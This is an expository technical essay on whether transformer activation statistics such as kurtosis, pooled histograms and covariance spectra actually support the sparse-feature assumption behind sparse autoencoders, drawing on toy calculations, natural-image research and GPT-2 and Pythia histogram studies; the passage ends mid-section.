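# What transformer activation statistics show about the assumption of sparse features

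## The sparse-feature assumption and the statistics used to test it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each attention block (which brings in information from other tokens) and each MLP block (a small network that works on one token at a time) then adds its output to the vector. The vector's value for one token at one point in the network is an activation.

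Training sets these numbers, and a single entry usually has no plain meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, therefore look for a better description of activations. The most popular one treats each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set, where each direction stands for some property of the text. To find such a set, researchers train small networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations. An SAE produces a set of directions even if the description is false, so we need to work out what the description implies and check whether the activations fit it.

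### Features, directions and superposition

Much of the vocabulary comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic. A feature, in their usage, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this passage is in French", and each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activation is

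$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i f_i.$$

The activation has to be a linear function of the strengths $a_i$, but the strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text.

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than dimensions, $N > n$. This causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

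Sparsity keeps the error from superposition low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features that share one dimension. Let $x = a_1 - a_2$, where each feature's strength $a_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A simple rule reads any positive value of $x$ as the first feature and any negative value as the second. This rule fails only when both features are on, because then $x = 0$ and they look absent. If the features switch on independently, the rule fails with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one token in ten thousand, and the rule recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. At $p = 0.3$, it recovers only 57%. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

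Superposition, like the $p^2$ in this calculation, depends separately on how often features are on and on how they co-occur. Two features that always appeared together would cancel every time, leaving no trace of either in the activation, while features that never appeared together would never collide.

### What a sparse autoencoder fits

In a toy model the experimenter knows the directions. In a language model nobody does, and dictionary learning is the attempt to estimate them from activations alone. The SAE that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained has an encoder and a decoder:

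$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $z_i$ is a latent, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. They fitted theirs to the neurons of an MLP block, but the same recipe applies to the residual stream. Training minimises, summed over tokens,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

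The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term, an L1 penalty, increases with the total size of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. The length of the $d_i$ is fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match.

An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, tends to leave only a few latents active. Suppose the point (1, 1) must be reconstructed exactly from three unit directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them. The diagonal alone needs a coefficient of 1.41, while the two axes together need coefficients that add up to 2. The L1 penalty is lowest when only the diagonal is used. A penalty on the sum of squares is lowest when all three directions are used, with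 coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71.

There is a statistical way to read the same penalty. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted sparse sums of this kind to photographs, and they pointed out that a sparseness cost can double as the negative logarithm of a prior probability. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, worked with the case that matters here. Suppose each data point is a weighted sum of directions plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose each coefficient has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-\beta|a_i|}$. That density has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. By Bayes' rule the most probable coefficients are those that minimise

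$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i |a_i|.$$

Multiply through by $2\sigma^2$ and this is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$, apart from the constant offset $b_d$. A Gaussian prior would have given the sum of squares. (Because ReLU allows no negative latents, an SAE in effect uses only the positive half of the Laplace curve.)

The analogy is inexact in two ways. First, an SAE's encoder computes coefficients with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU per token, rather than searching for the most probable ones. Bricken and colleagues preferred this, partly because they were concerned that a stronger solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Second, a Laplace variable is often small but essentially never exactly zero, so the distribution has the wrong shape if features are really on or off. Olshausen and Millman's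 *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* describes an alternative, with a narrow Gaussian for inactive coefficients and a broad one for active coefficients. The L1 penalty is therefore a convenient way to get sparse codes, but its success would not show that feature strengths follow a Laplace distribution.

### Four claims in one assumption

The sparse-feature assumption sounds like a single idea. It contains at least four:

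1. Linearity: features contribute to the activation by adding up, each along its own direction.
2. Sparsity: only a few of the many features are active on any one token.
3. Independence between features: whether one feature is active gives no information about whether another is.
4. Independence between tokens: the features active on one token give no information about those active on the next.

Any of these could hold while the others fail. They also have different standing in the SAE objective.

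Linearity is a hard constraint on the decoder, which can only add directions. Any part of an activation that is not such a sum ends up in the reconstruction error. On its own, however, linearity has very little content, because any vector is a weighted sum of $n$ basis vectors. It also doesn't follow from the fact that blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, since they do so whatever the outputs encode. As Elhage and colleagues note, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The claim gains content if the features are named beforehand. One can then check, for instance, whether the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball matches the representation of a picture with both, a test that *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate additivity. The claim also gains content if the sum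 has to be short, which brings in sparsity. Klindt and colleagues treat linearity and sparsity separately. Their framework starts with a linear map from features to activations and introduces sparsity only for recovering the features.

That recovery is the main reason for assuming sparsity. With more unknown strengths than dimensions, the equation for $x$ has infinitely many solutions. If only $k$ of the $N$ strengths are nonzero, results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a suitable solver can find them from on the order of $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions, provided the directions are spread out enough. The SAE objective also imposes sparsity, and the researcher controls how much, through $\lambda$ in an L1 SAE and $K$ in a TopK SAE. A TopK SAE keeps exactly the $K$ largest latents on each token, so its L0, the average number of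 latents active per token, is $K$. A low L0 is therefore not evidence that the underlying activations are sparse. Evidence would have to come from comparing the reconstruction error at that L0 with the error on data that lack sparse features.

Whether an SAE assumes that features are independent depends on how it enforces sparsity. The L1 penalty is a sum over latents, which in the Bayesian reading corresponds to a product of priors, so the latents are independent under the prior. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which penalize the number of active latents instead of their size. In TopK SAEs, the latents are dependent because once $K$ of them are active, no others can be. Independence between features then enters only through the justification for the method, as in the $p^2$ calculation above and the simplest toy models, where Elhage and colleagues make all features independent before they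 turn to correlated ones.

Even where the penalty implies independence, this is only a default assumption, and the fitted latents can still be strongly correlated. But correlation between features can make the SAE learn the wrong directions. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are always on together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2, while one merged latent along the diagonal reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of 1.41. An SAE that minimises its loss will therefore learn the merged latent, and its dictionary will contain neither of the two features.

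The SAE training set-up assumes that tokens are independent, and arguments for SAEs seldom defend this assumption. The encoder sees one token at a time, and the penalty is summed over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priors in Time* that this is equivalent to a prior under which each token's latents are drawn independently from the same distribution. Shuffling all the tokens in a corpus would therefore leave the best L1 dictionary unchanged. The case for superposition does not depend on independence between tokens, because it concerns how one vector can hold many features. It would hold even if neighbouring tokens shared nearly all their features.

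### Kurtosis, computed three ways

Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is the statistic used most often in this debate. For a quantity $y$ with mean $\mu$, it is the average of $(y-\mu)^4$ divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, so many writers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavier tails.

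Eight zeros, one 1 and one −1 have a mean of 0, and their variance and average fourth power are both 0.2. Their kurtosis is 0.2 / 0.2² = 5, so their excess kurtosis is 2. Five 1s and five −1s also have a mean of 0, but their variance and average fourth power are both 1, so their kurtosis is 1 and their excess kurtosis is −2. Multiplying every value in either set by the same nonzero number doesn't change its kurtosis.

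Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it uses fourth powers. In a sample of 1,000 values from a standard Gaussian, replacing one value with 100 raises the kurtosis from about 3 to above 800. A high kurtosis can therefore come from a general tendency in the data or from a single value, and the kurtosis alone is not enough to determine which.

A second source of confusion is which values go into the formula. The activations form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream, and there are three natural ways to choose values from it.

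Pooled kurtosis is the kurtosis of all the values in the table taken together, the same values shown in a histogram of a whole batch of activations. It mixes differences between tokens, differences between coordinates, and the shape of the distribution within each.

Per-token kurtosis is the kurtosis of the entries in one row, averaged over many rows. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) introduced it to test for a privileged basis, meaning a coordinate system whose individual axes carry special structure that random directions lack. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, and so do the coordinates of a weighted sum of such directions. So if feature directions are unrelated to the axes, the kurtosis of a row should be close to 3, even if only one feature is active. Per-token kurtosis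 therefore tests whether features align with the axes, but cannot by itself show whether they are sparse.

To compute per-direction kurtosis, we fix a direction $u$, compute the projection $u \cdot x$ for every token, and take the kurtosis of the projections over tokens. Olshausen and Field similarly examined the histogram of each coefficient over many image patches. This is the version of kurtosis that can provide evidence about sparsity, because a feature that is absent from most tokens should produce a peak near zero and a long tail along its own direction, unless interference from other features obscures them. However, $u$ has to be chosen, and a coordinate axis, a random direction, an SAE's decoder direction and a direction found by deliberate search may all give different values on the same activations.

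An artificial example shows how much the versions of kurtosis can differ. Every token has the same twenty entries in the same positions: 10, −10, nine 1s and nine −1s, with all the signs flipped on half the tokens. Per-token kurtosis is 8.4, an excess of 5.4, and the pooled value is the same. But each coordinate takes just two values equally often across tokens, so its excess kurtosis is −2. Someone who saw only the pooled value might well take it for a sign of sparse features, even though each coordinate has the same nonzero magnitude on every token.

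Some claims can't be tested with any version of kurtosis. Reordering the tokens leaves all three values unchanged, so none of them carries information about independence between tokens. Shuffling the values along each direction separately removes every dependence between directions but leaves every per-direction kurtosis unchanged. Kurtosis can't test linearity either, because the formula applies to any collection of vectors, whatever process produced them.

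Those claims need other evidence, such as correlations between latents, similarity between neighbouring tokens, or an SAE's reconstruction error. We need to know which measurements could count for or against each of the four claims and, when a result matches what sparse features would predict, what else could have produced it.

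## What sparse features predict, and what else makes heavy tails

Kurtosis along a direction, computed over tokens, can be evidence about sparsity, but only if we know what value sparse features would produce. A feature that is off on 99% of tokens has very high kurtosis on its own, but a projection mixes thousands of features, which pulls the kurtosis towards the Gaussian value. Sparse features therefore don't imply high kurtosis in every direction.

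### Mixing independent features

For a direction $w$ of length one, the sum $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$ gives

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i (w \cdot f_i)\, a_i.$$

The projection is a weighted sum of the feature strengths, and each weight is the overlap between $w$ and that feature's direction. Kurtosis itself follows no simple rule under addition, but the fourth cumulant does. For a quantity $y$ with mean $\mu$ it is

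$$\kappa_4(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu)^4\big] - 3\,\mathrm{Var}(y)^2,$$

and dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves the two properties we need. The fourth cumulants of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by $c$ multiplies its fourth cumulant by $c^4$. Variances add too, with a factor of $c^2$. So if the feature strengths are independent of one another,

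$$\text{excess kurtosis of } w \cdot x = \frac{\sum_i (w \cdot f_i)^4\, \kappa_4(a_i)}{\Big(\sum_i (w \cdot f_i)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(a_i)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose $k$ features, each with excess kurtosis $\gamma$, contribute equally to the projection. The numerator of the projection's excess kurtosis grows in proportion to $k$ and the denominator in proportion to $k^2$, so the excess is $\gamma/k$. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) includes a similar lemma, in which dense mixing shrinks excess kurtosis in proportion to one over the dimension. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms, none of them dominant, is close to Gaussian whatever the distributions of the terms.

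### An example with 100 active features

Suppose a residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and 16,384 features. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector. Each feature is on with probability $p = 100/16{,}384$, about 0.6%, independently of the others, so L0 is 100 on average. When a feature is on, its strength is drawn from a standard Gaussian.

A single coefficient has mean 0, variance $p$ and an average fourth power of $3p$. Its excess kurtosis is $3p/p^2 - 3 = 3/p - 3$, or about 489.

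Now choose $w$ at random. Its overlap with each feature direction is close to a Gaussian draw with variance 1/2,048, so the average fourth power of the overlap is about $3/2{,}048^2$. The formula gives

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times \frac{3}{2{,}048^2} \times 3p(1-p)}{\Big(16{,}384 \times \frac{p}{2{,}048}\Big)^2} = \frac{9(1-p)}{16{,}384\,p} \approx 0.09.$$

The number of dimensions cancels. Since $16{,}384\,p$ is L0, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is roughly 9/L0.

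Finally, let $w$ be the direction of one feature. That feature has an overlap of 1 with $w$ and contributes a variance of $p$, about 0.006. Interference from the other features adds a variance of 100/2,048, or 0.049, which is eight times as much. The total variance is therefore nine times the feature's own. Because the formula divides by the squared variance, the feature's excess kurtosis of 489 shrinks by a factor of 81, to 6.0. The other features' fourth cumulants raise the total to 6.1.

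The table gives the same calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Setting | One coefficient | Random direction | A feature's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 489 | 0.09 | 6.1 |
| Every active feature has strength 1 | 159 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| 10 features active on average | 4,912 | 0.90 | 61 |
| 131,072 features, still 100 active | 3,929 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

The features in the last row are eight times rarer than those in the first, but the kurtosis along a feature's own direction is lower. The interference is the same, because 100 features are still on, but each feature is on for so few tokens that its values there add little to the average, even when raised to the fourth power. At this level of interference, kurtosis along a feature's own direction peaks at about 15, for a feature that is on for 4% or 5% of tokens, and is lower for rarer features. A rare feature may still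 be easy to see in the tail of a histogram. In the last row, values beyond 4.5 standard deviations of the interference are more than ten times as common as they would be from interference alone.

These figures are approximate because the calculation replaces sums over features with their averages. This matters little, since the random-direction value varies by only about 1% from one direction to the next. Making all strengths positive, as in an SAE, also changes little, because the mean of a rare feature is close to zero. Unequal features matter more. If feature $i$ is on with probability $p_i$ and has mean square strength $v_i$ when it is on, the effective number $(\sum_i p_i v_i)^2 / \sum_i p_i v_i^2$ replaces L0 in the 9/L0 rule. This number is small if a few features carry most of the variance. The strengths of features when they are on also need not be Gaussian. Forré gives the example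 of a variable that is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise takes the value $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. Its excess kurtosis is zero, so such a feature would add nothing to the numerator, and one that was on more often would lower it.

### What a near-Gaussian projection tells us

With 100 sparse features in superposition, projections along random directions should have an excess kurtosis of 0.09, so near-Gaussian projections are not evidence against sparsity. The features in the example are even recoverable in principle, because the compressed-sensing threshold of $k \ln(N/k)$ dimensions is about 510 here, a quarter of those available. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) use this threshold in simulations with random projections in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*.

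Near-Gaussian projections do not support sparsity either, because Gaussian data look almost the same. They cannot look exactly the same. By a theorem of Cramér's, a sum of independent terms is exactly Gaussian only if every term is Gaussian. In practice, though, it takes about 27,000 independent tokens before a value of 0.09 lies three standard errors from zero, and even then it need not come from features. For activations with mean zero, the typical excess kurtosis along a random direction depends only on how much tokens differ in length:

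$$\text{excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(\lVert x \rVert^2)}{\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2\big)^2}.$$

In the example, the squared length has a mean of 100 and a variance of about 300, which gives 0.09 again. Gaussian tokens rescaled so that their lengths varied by about 9% would also give 0.09.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that, under weak conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look like a scale mixture of Gaussians. (A scale mixture multiplies Gaussian values by a size that varies from sample to sample.) *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The conditions are that, as the dimension grows, the distribution of the vectors' squared lengths divided by the dimension converges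 to a fixed distribution, and two independently drawn vectors become nearly perpendicular. The distribution of lengths then determines the mixture.

In one of their examples, each coordinate is almost always zero, and the number of nonzero coordinates follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. Most projections still look like a mixture of Gaussians, with an excess kurtosis of $3/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$ that is 0.03, which matches the table's second row. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections "look normal".

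When all the vectors have nearly the same length, the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, summarizes this case: if the vectors are also nearly perpendicular, most projections are close to Gaussian regardless of the structure of the data. Suppose, for instance, that every token has exactly one of the 16,384 features, always at strength 1, which is the sparsest possible code. All tokens then have the same length, and the excess kurtosis is about zero along a random direction but about 200 along a feature's own direction. The features are dependent because the presence of one excludes all the others. Without independence, the 9/L0 rule fails, and a near-Gaussian random projection gives no information about how many features are active.

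Trying more random directions is impractical. Meckes shows that, for data that meet her conditions, the expected number of tries needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian projection grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Informative directions have to come from a deliberate search or a fitted dictionary.

### Heavy tails without features

High kurtosis doesn't establish that features are sparse, because data with no sparse features can have high kurtosis in every direction. This happens if we draw each token's activation vector from a Gaussian with mean zero, then multiply a random 1% of the vectors by ten. Some transformers do produce a few tokens whose activation vectors have far larger norms than the rest.

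Write $s$ for the multiplier, which is 1 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the others. Any projection is $s$ times a Gaussian value, and a Gaussian has kurtosis 3, so the kurtosis of the projection is

$$\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[s^2]\big)^2} = \frac{3\,(0.99 + 0.01 \times 10^4)}{(0.99 + 0.01 \times 10^2)^2} = \frac{302.97}{3.96} \approx 76.5.$$

The kurtosis does not depend on the Gaussian's covariance, so it is the same along every direction, whether a coordinate axis, a random direction, or an SAE's decoder direction. The excess kurtosis is 73.5, twelve times the value along a true feature's direction in the main example. A researcher who trained an SAE on these data would measure high kurtosis along every decoder direction, even though the data contain no features.

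Two checks help distinguish sparse features from a scale mixture. The first is to compare kurtosis across directions. In the sparse example, excess kurtosis is 0.09 along a random direction and 6.1 along a feature's own direction, while in the scale mixture it is the same along every direction. A high value along a learned direction is therefore little evidence of sparse features until we compare it with the value along random directions. The second check is to divide each token's vector by its length before projecting. If the variance is spread over many dimensions, this reduces the scale mixture's excess kurtosis to about 0. In the sparse example, it leaves most of the 6.1 because the lengths vary by only about 9%.

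Real activations could have both sparse features and a few tokens whose activation vectors are much longer than the rest. All directions would then have high kurtosis, and feature directions would have somewhat more. The long vectors would account for most of the raw kurtosis, so the effect of sparsity would show up only in the difference between directions, or after rescaling the vectors.

### The precedent in natural images

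Vision scientists ran into this ambiguity in the 1990s. Olshausen and Field had fitted sparse sums of patterns to photographs, and the resulting patterns were small, oriented and edge-like, similar to those that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions along which data look as non-Gaussian as possible, gave similar patterns. The outputs of filters with these shapes have a sharp peak at zero and long tails, and this high kurtosis seemed to be a sign that the filters had found the components from which images are built.

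Variation in local contrast can also produce heavy tails. A patch of sky is nearly uniform, while foliage changes a lot from pixel to pixel. Any filter whose weights sum to zero gives small outputs on the sky and large ones on the foliage, so its outputs over a whole photograph form a scale mixture. This variation in local variance alone predicts the kurtosis of such filters' outputs well. Maximising kurtosis is also a poor way to find useful filters. In one comparison, the filter with the highest kurtosis took the difference between two neighbouring pixels and had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of those tested.

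*Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (Wainwright and Simoncelli, 1999) turned this idea into a model in which each filter output is a Gaussian value times a hidden scale, and nearby outputs have related scales. The model accounts for the heavy tails and for a pattern that independent components cannot produce, in which the neighbours of a large-magnitude output tend to be large in magnitude too, even if the outputs are uncorrelated. Dividing the outputs by an estimate of the local scale made them close to Gaussian.

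The two explanations conflict sharply. *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) contrasts data made by linearly mixing independent components with elliptical data, whose surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. Gaussian scale mixtures with a single shared scale are elliptical. Only Gaussian data belong to both classes. Whitening elliptical data, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, makes the distribution the same in all directions. ICA then has no special directions to find, though it will still return a set of them.

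To decide between the two, Lyu and Simoncelli compared how kurtosis varied with direction in pairs of filter outputs and in two kinds of synthetic data. One kind kept each vector's length but randomised its direction, and the other kept each component's histogram but drew the components independently. The outputs of filters close together in the image were better described as elliptical than as a mix of independent components. Adjusting the lengths of the whitened vectors to match those of a Gaussian also removed much more dependence than ICA did.

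Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much ICA reduces multi-information, the total statistical dependence among filter outputs, on about 40,000 image patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Their baseline was random whitening, which removes correlations and then rotates the data at random, leaving filters with no meaningful shape. Random whitening reduced multi-information substantially compared with raw pixels, and ICA improved on that reduction by only 3.2% for colour images and 2.4% for grey ones. Bethge had earlier found a gain of under 5% for grey images. Other researchers had reported an advantage of more than 100% on the same colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce that result, or trace the cause of the difference, because the earlier work did not make clear how its numbers were estimated. They avoided estimates based on sample kurtosis,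 which easily overstate dependence.

They also fitted a spherical model, in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its length. This model has two free parameters, whereas ICA on the colour patches fits a rotation with more than ten thousand. The table shows how many bits per component each model saved on held-out patches, relative to random whitening.

| Model | Colour images | Grey images |
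|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Spherical model | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In their most direct test, they shuffled each ICA coefficient separately across patches to remove the dependence between coefficients, then measured the shuffled data along random directions. The distributions they had fitted to the coefficients of colour patches imply an excess kurtosis of about 6 per coefficient. By the formula for independent features, a random mixture of about 144 such coefficients should have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.1. The shuffled data were indeed close to Gaussian, but the real patches roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 3, along the same directions. Most of the heavy tail in a random direction therefore came from coefficients that were large on the same patches, and independent sparse components could not have produced it.

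Even given the spherical model, the learned filters capture something real, though far less than their kurtosis suggested. In preliminary work, Eichhorn and colleagues got an improvement of about 10% by combining oriented filters with a correction for scale, but the correction alone did only 2% worse.

The ICA models in these tests had only as many components as dimensions, so their weak results on images do not show that an SAE, whose dictionary has more directions than dimensions, would do equally badly against the same controls. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding also allowed more components than dimensions, and it added Gaussian noise. Eichhorn and colleagues expected that a model of that kind might fit images as well as the spherical model or better, but nobody had yet compared the two.

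## The measured shape of activation histograms

A quick way to look at a transformer's activations is to put all their entries into one histogram. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey by Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor of the AI safety company Conjecture, does this for GPT-2 medium, one of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. It pools the residual-stream values over a sequence of text at two points, after the first attention block and deeper in the network. Both histograms have a central hump that looks "nearly Gaussian" and a few extreme values far out in the tails.

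They attributed the hump to the central limit theorem, since each value is a sum of many contributions. They were puzzled that the network keeps specific details, because one would expect such strong mixing to destroy information. But a Gaussian shape need not mean that information is lost, since a rotation can make every coordinate look Gaussian, and rotating back restores the original vectors.

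In GPT-2 small, the extreme values recurred in the same two coordinates, one positive and one negative, across many tokens and blocks. Researchers call such a coordinate an outlier dimension. Setting the outliers to zero changes the model's loss a lot, so the network depends on them in some way.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plots histograms of activations from three blocks of Llama-3-8B. The values entering the attention and MLP parts are roughly Gaussian, while those inside these parts have the sharper peak and longer tails of a Laplace distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025) also describes the vectors before the MLP as single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers.

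### How Gaussian is "nearly Gaussian"?

Conjecture published plots without fits or tests, and commenters disputed the label. Fabien Roger found that some of the curves fit exponential decay but not a Gaussian. He argued that if a language model were a collection of many small independent heuristics, its activations should be much closer to Gaussian, so the plots are evidence against that view.

A logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with exponential tails, has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Under the rough 9/L0 rule, independent features would give that value along a random direction only if about seven or eight of them were active. If single coordinates really had such tails, then a handful of features would carry most of the variance, features would tend to switch on together, or tokens' activation vectors would differ a lot in length.

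Another commenter had seen tails between $e^{-x^2}$ and $e^{-x}$ in unpublished work, usually closer to $e^{-x}$, and suggested the logistic distribution as a better model. The commenter also noted that the shape depends heavily on the direction, and that directions read by neurons optimised for sparsity often gave skewed or two-peaked distributions. If so, a single histogram averages over very different shapes.

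A third objection was that a mixture of Gaussians would look just like these plots. If each natural class of text produces its own Gaussian, and most of the classes have similar means, the total is a single hump with heavy tails and some apparent outliers. The heavy tails would then come from differences between classes of text, and no individual feature would have to be rare.

In November 2024 another researcher fitted distributions to the activations instead of judging their shape by eye. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the input sentences, 200 for each combination of ten subjects (such as economics and American football) and twelve attributes (such as being in Japanese or in all upper case). The researcher ran them through three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, ranging from roughly 100 million to 1 billion parameters. For each combination and each layer, the researcher pooled all the residual-stream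 values and compared how well several families of distributions fit them.

In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution and two close relatives, the generalised logistic and the hyperbolic secant, fitted best in 85% of cases. Student's t-distribution with very few degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, fitted best in 7.4%. In the GPT-2 models, the t-distribution fitted best in 37% of cases, and the logistic group in about two thirds of the remaining cases. The last layer of the smallest Pythia model unusually had two nearly symmetrical peaks.

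These results favour Roger's reading of the curves over the word "Gaussian", but they are weaker evidence about the cause. The best fit is only the best of the candidates tested, and with at least 150,000 values in each pool, even a small departure from a Gaussian could make another family fit better. The logistic, hyperbolic secant and t-distributions are also all scale mixtures of Gaussians, so the fits aren't evidence against the mixture explanation. The t-distributions fitted in Pythia had between 2 and 3.7 degrees of freedom. A t-distribution with four or fewer has infinite kurtosis, which is a practical problem because the kurtosis of a sample then tends to keep growing with the sample's size.

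### What pooling hides

Both histogram studies treated entries from all coordinates as draws from one distribution. But coordinates can differ in mean and variance, and those differences alone can produce everything described so far.

Take a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates, each exactly Gaussian over tokens and independent of the others. Let half of them have standard deviation 1 and the other half 2.1, all with mean zero. For zero-mean Gaussian coordinates with variances $\sigma_j^2$, the pooled excess kurtosis is

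$$\frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}_j(\sigma_j^2)}{\big(\mathrm{mean}_j\,\sigma_j^2\big)^2} = \frac{3 \times 1.705^2}{2.705^2} \approx 1.2,$$

which is the logistic value. A factor of two between coordinates is enough.

Now let 990 coordinates have mean 0 and ten have mean 10, all with standard deviation 1. The histogram has a main peak at 0 and a small bump at 10, about 1% as high, and the pooled excess kurtosis is 23.5. In both cases, subtracting each coordinate's mean over tokens and dividing by its standard deviation leaves an exact Gaussian.

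The 2024 fits did show small secondary modes on both sides of the main hump. The researcher found them by smoothing each histogram and running a peak finder set to risk missing real peaks rather than report false ones. The number of modes on the right stayed fairly constant through the network, while the number on the left tended to fall with depth. The modes were clearest for Japanese sentences. The researcher saw none of the isolated outliers that Conjecture had reported, even in the GPT-2 models, and thought that what had looked like outliers were actually these modes.

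The two descriptions may be of the same thing. An outlier dimension whose values cluster around a large mean would look like a stray spike in a coarse histogram and a secondary mode in a smoothed one. Each of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates supplies 0.13% of the values, which is consistent with bumps that are visible only on zooming in. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) also shows large values persisting in the same few coordinates across the layers of several GPT-2 models. It is still only a hypothesis that outlier dimensions cause the side modes. Deleting those coordinates and checking whether the bumps disappear would test it directly.

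The hypothesis matters for a second experiment, in which the same researcher tried to predict a sentence's subject and attribute from its activation values alone, ignoring which coordinate each value came from. The researcher used 80% of the sentences to estimate a smooth density of values for each combination of subject and attribute, then assigned each remaining sentence to the combination that made its values most likely. One version used all the values, and the other used only those in the secondary modes in the tails, often just tens of values per layer.

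The version with only the tails did better in four of the six models. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, rose by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. The tails-only version failed almost completely in the two smaller Pythia models, and the reason is unknown. Japanese was easy to detect, Spanish and upper-case text less so. Many subjects scored between 0.2 and 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing.

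If outlier dimensions supply the tails, the results don't support the researcher's suggestion that extreme values might carry meaning regardless of their position in the vector. When one coordinate sits near 10 and another near −15, you can tell from the size of a value which coordinate it came from, so the method still has position information. Prediction could also succeed without sparse features, by using a coordinate that is large on every token and shifts a little with the language.

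Pooling coordinates can hide sparsity as well as falsely suggest it. If one coordinate in 1,000 had an excess kurtosis of 489, like a single feature in the earlier example, and the others were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the pooled excess kurtosis would be only 0.49.

### Covariance spectra

The covariance matrix of activations gives another reason to expect unequal coordinates. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, ordered from largest to smallest, are the variances along its principal directions. Conjecture ran about 10,000 text sequences through GPT-2 small and found that the eigenvalues for residual-stream activations roughly followed a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions carry most of the variance.

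A spectrum like this can produce heavy-tailed histograms without any other structure. Suppose the activations are exactly Gaussian and the principal directions are random relative to the $n$ coordinates. Each coordinate's variance is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues, with random weights that have mean $1/n$ and variance close to $2/n^2$. Putting this into the pooling formula gives

$$\text{pooled excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{6}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

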